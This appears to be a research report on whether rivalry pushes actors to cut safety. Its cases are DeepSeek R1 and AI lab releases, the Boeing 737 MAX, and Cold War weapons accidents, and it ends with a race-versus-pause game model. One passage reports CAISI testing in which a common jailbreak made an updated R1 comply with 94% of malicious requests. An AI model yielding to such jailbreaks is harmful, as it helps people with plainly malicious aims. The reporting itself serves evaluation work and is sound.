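| 23 January | Trump signs an order on American leadership in AI | Very unlikely |
| 23 January | OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a web browser | No. The press had reported the planned January launch in November |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Not the date, which OpenAI had announced in December |
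| 2 February | OpenAI releases Deep Research, an agent that writes reports | Perhaps the date |
| 11 February | Vice President JD Vance speaks at the Paris AI summit | Perhaps some of the emphasis |
| 14 February | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | Little sign of it |
| 3 June | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Perhaps its new work on foreign models |
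| 5 August | OpenAI releases a model with open weights | Probably in part |

Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The speech fits the idea that a closer rival makes a government less cautious, but it also fits what the Republicans had promised before the election. He also objected at length to European regulation, which DeepSeek had not changed.

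Britain's institute kept testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities under its new name, but dropped work on bias and free speech. The American institute changed more. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the institute's tasks include assessing the capabilities of "adversary" AI and the state of international competition. The institute still helps companies test their models. R1 may therefore have changed what it studied, but a new administration that disliked its predecessor's safety policy would probably have renamed the institute anyway.

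### Which of the four choices moved?

R1 most likely changed the timing of OpenAI's releases, given Altman's promise. But o3-mini came out when OpenAI had said it would, and the full o3 model reached the public 117 days after OpenAI announced it on 20 December. R1 is most likely to have hastened the launch of Deep Research, since OpenAI had given no date for it. OpenAI published a safety report on Deep Research on 25 February, more than three weeks after the launch, but said in the report that it had run its safety tests before launching. Outsiders can't tell how many days earlier Deep Research launched because of R1 without seeing OpenAI's internal schedule.

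There is even less evidence that R1 shortened testing. METR had more time to test o3 that spring than it had to test o1-preview, before R1 existed, and the account of OpenAI's own hurried tests of o3 named only American rivals.

R1 also put little direct pressure on developers to build agents. It could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, which DeepSeek's paper listed as a limitation. When R1 came out, OpenAI had been working on Operator for months, and Anthropic had released a computer-operating model in October 2024. A free chatbot might have encouraged companies to sell agents that customers would still pay for, but this is speculation.

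A change in willingness to pause would have been hard to see, since no frontier developer had paused or was about to. R1 could only give people new arguments against a pause, such as the one in Amodei's essay. He expected AI smarter than almost all people in 2026 or 2027 and thought it would need millions of chips. If China could not get them, the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI would help build better AI. He concluded that export controls were even more important than they had been a week earlier.

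Amodei was arguing for slowing a rival down, which could make a race safer because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead lets the leader take more care. But he also described a future in which losing the lead could give China military dominance, which raises enmity, the model's other variable. He did not propose using the extra time for safety work. He had argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, so R1 gave him a new occasion to argue his view but did not change it.

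R1's clearest effect on a company may be on a choice outside the four, whether to publish a model's weights. On 31 January Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025), and OpenAI published the weights of a model that August. The connection to R1 is disputable. An analyst named Rao told Fortune (2025) that such a model would not be a big reaction to DeepSeek, because some customers need models they can run on their own machines. OpenAI had also postponed the release in July, saying it needed time for more safety tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a stronger rival always meant less testing.

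R1 therefore gives little support to the claim that race intensity is a common cause of risky choices. It probably led to slightly earlier releases, and arguments against a pause became more forceful, but there is no good evidence that it changed testing or work on agents. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because OpenAI may already have felt so much pressure from American rivals that one more competitor added little.

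### Did China catch up?

R1 came unusually close to the frontier. It scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, while OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. But by December 2025 the gap had grown from about three points to almost nine, with the strongest Chinese models at about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154. The frontier on this index was rising by 14 points a year.

The US government's tests show a similar lag. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, the updated version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes CAISI, used these results to declare that American AI "dominates", so the department had an interest in the outcome. In November, CAISI rated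 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's.

In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one maths competition and came within three points of it on two others. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its tests before seeing the results. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

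China did become more competitive on price. In 2025 a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model, but DeepSeek's later V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Downloads of DeepSeek's models also rose almost elevenfold between January and September 2025.

Later estimates still disagreed. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the performance gap had fallen to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). When Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that America was in danger of losing the race and argued for a hands-off approach to regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But the joint tests in *UK AISI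 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less skilled at cybersecurity than the newest frontier models. In late November, Ahmed still said the gap could be as much as nine months.

All these figures describe a race in which American companies keep going. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that some of China's progress depends on American models and chips. Chinese developers might therefore slow down too if American ones did. If a third of their progress came from American sources that a pause would cut off, closing an eight-month gap would take 12 months.

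Americans' beliefs about the gap seem to have changed much more than the gap itself. On Epoch's index, Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind since 2023, so R1 made many people aware of a rival that had been close for some time. In 2026 the German broadcaster DW described China as having gone "in the blink of an eye" from up to five years behind to a few months.

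## What does the Boeing 737 MAX show about safety under competition?

Outsiders can rarely see why an AI developer shortened a test or moved a launch date. Much more is public about Boeing's decisions on the 737 MAX, because congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, its regulator, airlines and others after two of the planes crashed. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and contracts it quotes are therefore stronger evidence than its judgments.

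### The order that changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival in passenger jets, launched the A320neo, an existing model with new engines, and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told staff he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He expected Boeing to build a new small airliner by about the end of the decade.

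That spring, according to New York Times reporting that the House committee cites, the head of American Airlines told Boeing's chief executive that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, including 130 A320neos, and pledged to buy 100 737s of the existing model and 100 with new engines. Boeing announced the new version, later called the MAX, in August. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

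The Boeing case is better evidence of rivalry than most of the AI cases. Airbus moved first, Boeing reversed its plan within seven months, and the committee found that executives feared losing out to Airbus during the years it would take to develop a new design.

### Software that pilots did not know about

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

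Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which the programme's chief engineer described as a design objective. Airlines that already flew 737s would save money by staying with Boeing. The table lists documents and decisions that connect this sales advantage with safety.

| Date | Document or decision | Connection with simulator training |
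|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Contract with Southwest Airlines | Boeing owes a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the regulator requires simulator training |
| 2013 | Rejection of a backup speed indicator | Managers cite its cost and the risk to the training goal |
| June 2013 | Minutes of a Boeing meeting | Staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and training |
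| July 2014 | Press release | Boeing promises that 737 pilots will need no simulator course, two years before the regulator provisionally agrees |
| March 2017 | Email from the 737's chief technical pilot | He writes that Boeing will confront any regulator that tries to require simulator training |

Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have been about 7% to 8% of the profit per aircraft. But by January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. Even a company that cared only about money should have accepted the full $391 million penalty if simulator training would have cut the risk of such a loss by more than about two percentage points. Competition explains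 why Boeing was tempted to avoid the training, but it doesn't explain why Boeing judged the danger to be so small.

The minutes from 2013 are also the best evidence of why Boeing later left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

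The link between competition and the single sensor is weaker. The committee blames Boeing's faulty assumption that pilots could correct a malfunction. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Saving money on parts does not explain the design, since the MAX already carried a second sensor. Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors after the crashes.

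Boeing wanted to avoid attention to MCAS, which may have discouraged a closer look at the sensor. The company did not repeat its failure analysis after redesigning MCAS in 2016. But the chief engineer told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how the test pilot had fared. If so, he did not knowingly accept those risks to beat Airbus.

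### The schedule and the inspectors

Senior managers on the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room for milestones such as the first flight. The programme's general manager said one of its mantras was "the value of a day". After the first flight in 2016, Boeing rewarded the chief engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. These details fit a company that stood to lose a lot from delay, and the pressure to avoid such losses can weaken several safeguards at once.

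Boeing's cuts to testing have a more ordinary explanation, since their stated aim was to lower costs. In 2012 the company removed 2,000 hours of work from repeat tests of the aircraft's electronics, and considered removing 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. A company worried only about time would have kept the work and hired more people to do it.

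In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, warned that schedule pressure was harming quality. When he told the 737's general manager that the military would halt production over such problems, the manager allegedly replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. By then it had thousands of orders to fill, so it would have been reluctant to stop even without a competitor.

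The people who checked the MAX were also under pressure. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four representatives knew about the simulator test in which the pilot took more than ten seconds, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the result.

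The survey does not establish that the pressure came from competition with Airbus. The FAA's delegation of approval work to Boeing employees was not a response to the A320neo, and it had already failed on another aircraft. In January 2013 authorities grounded Boeing's 787 Dreamliner after battery fires, and accident investigators later found that both the FAA and Boeing's representatives had missed critical deficiencies in the batteries. Competition gave Boeing's managers a reason to want quick approval, and delegation meant that some of the people granting it worked for Boeing. An AI developer's safety testers are in a similar position, but they usually have no formal duty to a regulator.

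### Two crashes and a dismissed charge

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and lifted the order in November 2020.

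The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility under an agreement that postponed prosecution for three years. Two days before the three years ended, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, as a lawyer for the victims' families recounts on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud.

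But the case never reached trial. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families, Fortune (2025) reported. The department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He thought the deal did too little to hold Boeing accountable but ruled that he had no power to block it, FlightGlobal reported.

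The families then lost their challenge in the Fifth Circuit (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026), and in May the court refused to rehear it (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Civil cases have continued, and in 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

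The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. If that is right, the decisions about the manual and training, which have the clearest connection to winning orders, mattered most. The committee's broader explanation gives equal weight to the design of MCAS and the FAA's failures.

### How much did competition explain?

Airbus faced the same rivalry and also put new engines on an older design, but its A320neo has had no comparable pair of crashes. Rivalry alone was therefore not enough to produce a disaster. The two companies were not under equal pressure in 2011, though. Airbus had moved first, and its A320 stood higher off the ground, which left more room for larger engines. Boeing was responding to the loss of an exclusive customer with an aircraft that was harder to adapt. A fair comparison would also need Airbus's internal emails.

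Another explanation is that Boeing's managers cared too much about the share price. Many current and former employees told the committee that finance had gradually displaced engineering after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing ran "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". From 2013 to 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends, in total six times the estimated cost of a new airliner.

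Boeing could therefore probably have afforded both a new design and the test hours it cut. Competition from Airbus still seems to explain the shortage of time in 2011, because American Airlines was ready to order that summer and a new design would have taken years. Management seems a better explanation for the cuts to testing. The two explanations overlap, since a company that watches its share price closely will be more afraid of losing an order.

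A stronger regulator could have stopped several of these decisions regardless of Boeing's motives. The FAA let Boeing omit a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts, common in newly certified aircraft since 1982, partly because of the expense. FAA managers also overruled the agency's own safety experts on Boeing designs, including the 787's lightning protection. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules. If so, the rules left much to Boeing's judgment, which commercial pressure could influence.

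The history of air travel also counts against a simple link between competition and danger. American airlines have competed freely on fares since 1978, and flying has become much safer over that time. The committee called the MAX crashes extraordinary partly because aviation safety had improved so much over the previous two decades. Safety might have improved faster without competition, but competition evidently did not stop regulators and manufacturers from making aircraft safer.

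Investigators also studied the MAX because it crashed. Programmes that produce safe aircraft have deadlines, bonuses and anxious sales teams too, but nobody searches 600,000 pages of records for them. If nearly every airliner programme has a countdown clock, the one at Boeing does little to explain why this aircraft failed. The Southwest contract and the 2013 minutes are more informative because they connect a commercial goal with specific safety decisions.

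Even those documents are only partly about racing. Simulator training would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines, but would not necessarily have delayed it. Race intensity therefore explains the choice of new engines and the countdown clock better than the training promise. All three came from Boeing's desire to win orders, whether through speed or price.

Boeing's earlier decisions also led to later ones. Putting new engines on the old airframe created the need for MCAS, and the promise about training then gave Boeing a reason to downplay MCAS. The MAX is therefore weaker evidence for a common cause than its long list of failures suggests. Less pressure from Airbus in early 2011 might have prevented the whole sequence, but by 2016 it would probably have changed much less, because Boeing had already designed the aircraft and signed the Southwest contract.

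Boeing felt this pressure with only one major competitor. An airline that turns down one of the two large manufacturers usually buys from the other, and it may keep those aircraft for decades. The number of competitors is therefore a poor measure of how much each expects to lose by being late.

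## What did the Cold War arms race do to nuclear and missile safety?

Like Boeing, the United States and the Soviet Union each had one rival that mattered during the Cold War, but they feared losing a war, not just an aircraft order. If an intense race leads an actor to cut several safety corners at once, there should be evidence of it from the years around 1960. There is some, since both sides hurried weapons into service and took risks to keep them ready. But the two governments also stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years while alarm about the race was high.

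### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials came to believe in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs that might let Moscow destroy American bombers on the ground. According to an official intelligence estimate that November, the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

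No solid evidence supported the figure of 500. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the figure to an earlier forecast of 500 Soviet bombers. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force analysts kept the number and applied it to missiles. By August 1960 the intelligence services disagreed so much that their joint estimate gave three forecasts.

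| Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | About 200 | 700 |
| CIA | Between the other two | 400 |
| Army and Navy | About 50 | 200 |

The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave the lowest. This rivalry over money therefore caused some of the American fear of the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to that fear in February 1959 by announcing that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact.

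Satellites settled whether the missile gap was real. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, called the gap a hoax. That September a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably had been since 1959.

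After Sputnik, the American government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The first Atlas, America's first ICBM, went on alert on 31 October 1959, while engineers were still test-flying the design. According to its official history (1991), Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, retired the Atlas in April 1965. It retired the Titan I the same month, after only three years of service.

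The United States kept building missiles after it corrected its estimate of the Soviet force. By October 1962, a year after satellites had shown how few missiles the Soviets had, it had around 200 operational ICBMs. The Soviets were building too, and an American estimate published by the U.S. State Department projected that they would have 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. A 1968 paper in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The CIA had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The continued building gives it some support, although weapons programmes are hard to stop once governments have signed the contracts.

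### The R-16 explosion

The actual missile gap put pressure on Moscow. The first Soviet ICBM needed enormous launch facilities and could not stay fueled for long, so the Soviets deployed it at only one site. They intended its successor, the R-16, as an answer to the Atlas. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, drawing on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that the R-16's first launch was due in July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, then demanded a launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

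Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. Everyone who was not needed should then have left the area, but according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Nedelin stayed, along with the chief designer and about 150 others. Exhausted engineers kept working on the fuelled missile. The next evening a series of errors, including a wrongly set switch, led to an explosion on the launch pad. The Space Review puts the death toll between 60 and 150, including Nedelin. Moscow Radio announced that he had died in an air crash.

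Competition with the Atlas explains why the Soviets wanted the R-16 soon, but not why they set a deadline of 7 November, when nothing about the American force was going to change. According to *Nedelin Disaster*, an account on the site Aerospaceweb, Nedelin and the chief designer hoped to please Khrushchev. The sources disagree about how much the new deadline mattered. Chertok remembered a project running ahead of schedule, while the Aerospaceweb account describes many unsolved technical problems and a chief designer who reluctantly agreed to deliver the missile.

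The explosion closed the test range for about three months. Yet American intelligence detected R-16 launches on 2 February and 3 March 1961, well before the original July date. A planner who cared only about the schedule could have decided that the rush had succeeded, despite the deaths.

### The submarine K-19

The Soviets were also trying to match Polaris, the American missile that submarines could launch from underwater. According to a U.S. Defense Department history, they did not produce an equivalent submarine until 1970 and fielded less capable ones in the meantime. K-19 was one of these early missile submarines.

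During its trials, the Soviet nuclear submarine K-19 lost the rubber coating from its hull, and its reactor compartment flooded. War History Online's *The Unlucky Soviet Nuclear Submarine K-19, Nicknamed “Hiroshima”* blames the arms race for senior officials' neglect of many such faults. The navy commissioned the submarine on 30 April 1961, and its reactor lost its coolant on 4 July.

The crew prevented an explosion. In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006), former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev argued that the United States might have mistaken an explosion for an attack and started a third world war. The Soviet government kept the accident secret until 1990.

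This is weaker evidence about rivalry than the R-16 case. The claim that officials ignored faults because of the arms race comes from a popular history and isn't tied to a particular deadline. Poor construction is a competing explanation. The 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, a civilian power station, showed that Soviet reactors could fail badly without a military race.

### Bombers in the air

Strategic Air Command feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers before they could take off. In 1957 it began keeping some of them armed at the end of runways, ready to leave within 15 minutes. By July 1961 half the bomber force was on this kind of alert. General Thomas Power, who led the command from 1957 to 1964, also wanted armed bombers in the air at all times.

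The pressure came from a permanent shortage of warning time rather than a deadline, and its connection to the Soviet Union is unusually clear. Power told Congress in February 1959 that "we must impress Mr. Khrushchev" with the airborne force. B-52 crews flew 24-hour missions, later under the name Chrome Dome. As many as 12 armed bombers were in the air at once in ordinary times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), and crews made up to 75 flights a day during the Cuban missile crisis.

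The military had also given up the important precaution of carrying a bomb's nuclear material in a separate capsule. In 1957 a bomb fell 1,700 feet from a B-36 approaching a base in New Mexico. Its ordinary explosives left a crater 25 feet wide, but there was no nuclear explosion because the capsule was not inside. Newer bombs had the nuclear material sealed in. The National Security Archive notes that this made them ready for use but increased the risk of contamination. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, dismissed the chance of an accidental detonation as a "negligible factor".

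On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker while refuelling near Palomares, on the Spanish coast, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs detonated on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium. The Americans removed 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants, and took 11 weeks to recover the fourth bomb from the sea.

By then the command had cut Chrome Dome to four aircraft because it had more missiles and better early warning, but the flights continued for another two years. On 21 January 1968 a crew flying over Greenland placed extra seat cushions too close to a heat source, and the cabin filled with smoke. The crew abandoned the bomber, and six of the seven men survived. The plane crashed on the sea ice seven and a half miles from the American air base at Thule, and the explosives in all four bombs went off, according to the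 U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Workers removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water.

Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off these flights the next day, according to Nukestrat, a website on nuclear policy. The command's own history attributes the end of the programme to the rising cost of the flights and the growth of the missile force, as well as the accidents. Missiles in underground silos could survive an attack without flying over anyone. The arms race therefore created a reason to keep bombers in the air and later produced a safer substitute.

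### A pause that stopped safety tests

The United States and the Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1958, a year after Sputnik, when fear of losing the race was intense. This counts against the idea that rivalry makes every risky choice more likely at the same time.

The United States added seven new warhead designs to its stockpile during the moratorium, which covered tests but not deployment. One warhead that had problems was the W47, built for Polaris missiles. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) describe what happened at their laboratory, Lawrence Livermore.

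A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accident that sets off its ordinary explosives at a single point can't cause a significant nuclear explosion. Livermore's designers had not achieved this for the W47 when the testing moratorium began, and they couldn't run the tests to finish the work, so they fitted a mechanical safety device instead. Corrosion later stopped the device from arming fully in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled. A large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number grew as they aged. After the moratorium, Livermore replaced the part that triggers the nuclear explosion with a safer design and tested it.

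A dud warhead doesn't endanger a submarine's crew, so the immediate harm was to American deterrence. But the tests Livermore couldn't run were safety tests, which shows that a pause can stop safety work along with dangerous work. Miller and his co-authors were arguing against new limits on testing, so they had a strong reason to stress this example. The government could also have kept the W47 out of service until testing resumed. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that staff at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, treated delivery dates as absolute requirements. The problem arose because the government paused testing without pausing deployment. An AI pause that banned experiments on new models but let companies keep selling existing ones could have a similar flaw.

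The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in 1961 with a very large series of tests it had prepared in secret. By then the American laboratories were losing skilled staff.

In another case from the same years, the United States put safety ahead of readiness. During the moratorium, analysts realised that earlier tests of the B28 hydrogen bomb had not covered the worst kind of accident. Production slowed drastically, and Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. Scientists then used data from an old test to switch to a safer design. The delay may have prevented nuclear explosions at Palomares and Thule, where the bombs were B28s and their conventional explosives went off.

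### What became safer

Stevens' history shows that safety work grew during the worst years of the race. Between 1959 and 1961, engineers refitted weapons with sensors that keep a warhead from arming until they detect the conditions of a real flight. In the early 1960s they introduced permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Sandia set up a department for nuclear weapon safety in 1968–69 and worked on a "super-safe" bomb.

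These safeguards fit the cost-of-delay calculation, in which a racing actor keeps precautions that cost money and cuts those that take time. A lock or a sensor makes a weapon more expensive, but it doesn't take a bomber off alert. Grounding the B28 was an exception, because it did take time. The improvements were also incomplete. In 1974 Sandia was still questioning the safety of the bombs on alert aircraft. Engineers had designed most of those bombs for long storage and short journeys.

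In 1963 the two rivals also signed a treaty that confined their nuclear tests to underground sites. It reduced radioactive fallout, which harmed both countries, and let both keep developing weapons. President Kennedy promised to continue an aggressive programme of underground tests. The treaty is therefore good evidence that racing states can agree on a safety measure, but weak evidence that they will agree to slow down.

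### Accidents without a rival

The political scientist Scott Sagan offers a different explanation in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the State Department's note cites on Thule. He compares two theories. According to the first, organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they make safety a priority, train people well and build in backups. The second is the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", according to which serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where one failure quickly leads to the next.

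Sagan found a long series of close calls with nuclear weapons and concluded that the second theory explained them better, although the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion had seemed to support the first. He also argued that organisations learn poorly from such incidents because people hide mistakes and leaders protect their reputations.

The crew of the bomber that crashed near Thule was watching the base's early-warning radar so that, if communications failed, commanders could find out whether the Soviets had attacked. If the bomber had crashed onto the base, it could have cut communications and removed the observer at the same moment. That would have looked like an attack, so the safeguard had created a new way to start a war by mistake.

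All of this could happen without a rival, and the immediate causes of the B-52 crashes were ordinary too, including a weak wing, a blizzard and seat cushions. But rivalry with the Soviet Union affected how often crews were exposed to such mishaps. Air & Space Forces Magazine's account implies that the Air Force had about ten nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1957. It had five in 1958 alone, after Sputnik had increased the pace of operations.

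A rough calculation shows how the two explanations fit together. The first Chrome Dome crash came in January 1961, after about 6,000 airborne alert flights. If that was the normal rate, 12 flights a day would produce a crash about every 16 months, and four a day would produce one about every four years. Sagan's theory is about the crash rate per flight, which better training or maintenance could have lowered, while fear of a Soviet attack determined the number of flights. The estimate is crude because it rests on a single crash, and the cut to four aircraft was not followed by four years without a crash, since the crashes at Palomares and Thule were two years apart.

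## Does the race come from beliefs about timelines and advantage?

American officials in the late 1950s raced against Soviet missiles, most of which did not exist. A belief about a rival can therefore matter more than the rival's real strength, and this may also be true of AI. Race intensity is an expectation of loss, which can come from two quite different sources.

The race has two possible sources. The first is the competitors themselves. A developer with several close rivals loses customers whenever it is late, whatever it thinks about the future of AI. On this view, rivalry is an independent cause, and it grows as competitors become closer or more numerous. The second is the belief that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is near and that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage. If those beliefs come first, they largely produce the rivalry.

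The causal chains look like this:

- From competitors: a rival launches a better product, customers start to leave, each month of delay costs more, and the developer takes more risks.
- From beliefs: a company or government decides that superintelligence is a few years away and that second place is worthless. Delay then seems very costly even if the nearest rival is far behind. Beliefs can also create competitors. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.
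- A loop between them: talk of a race attracts investment, which pays for chips and researchers, so AI improves sooner. Better models help to build the next ones, superintelligence seems nearer, and rivals who see the spending increase their own.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A merger between two developers would reduce the pressure to race under the first explanation but barely under the second, because the merged company could still fear China. Good evidence that superintelligence is decades away would reduce it mainly under the second.

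### How much is winning worth?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety work. A state that wins by racing loses control of its AI 15% of the time, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and its AI is safe.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if it doesn't matter who wins. Losing control means a loss of C for both states.

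Suppose the two states are equally capable and technological uncertainty is σ = 0.1, one of the paper's settings. If both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. Suppose also that C is 1.2, so that losing control is slightly worse than winning is good.

If the winner takes everything, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing against a paused rival is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.2), or about 0.55, so each state would race. If W is only 0.7, the loser keeps 0.3, so pausing is worth 0.65 and racing about 0.60. Each state would then rather pause, provided the other does too. Only the value of winning differs between the two cases, since the rival and the danger are the same.

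The table applies the paper's formulas to other values of C. An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing course alone.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Only racing is stable | Both racing and pausing are stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C below 1.59 | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | C above 8.86 |
| 0.7 | C below 0.81 | C from 0.81 to 5.91 | C above 5.91 |

The gap between the rivals also matters, and a wider gap is sometimes more dangerous. With W at 1 and C at 2, two equally matched states could sustain a joint pause. If one pulled far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both paused, the other would win 27% of the time by pausing but 62% by racing, so it would race and the pause would collapse.

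These results depend on both states knowing C and choosing only once, which is unrealistic for governments.

### When more danger doesn't help

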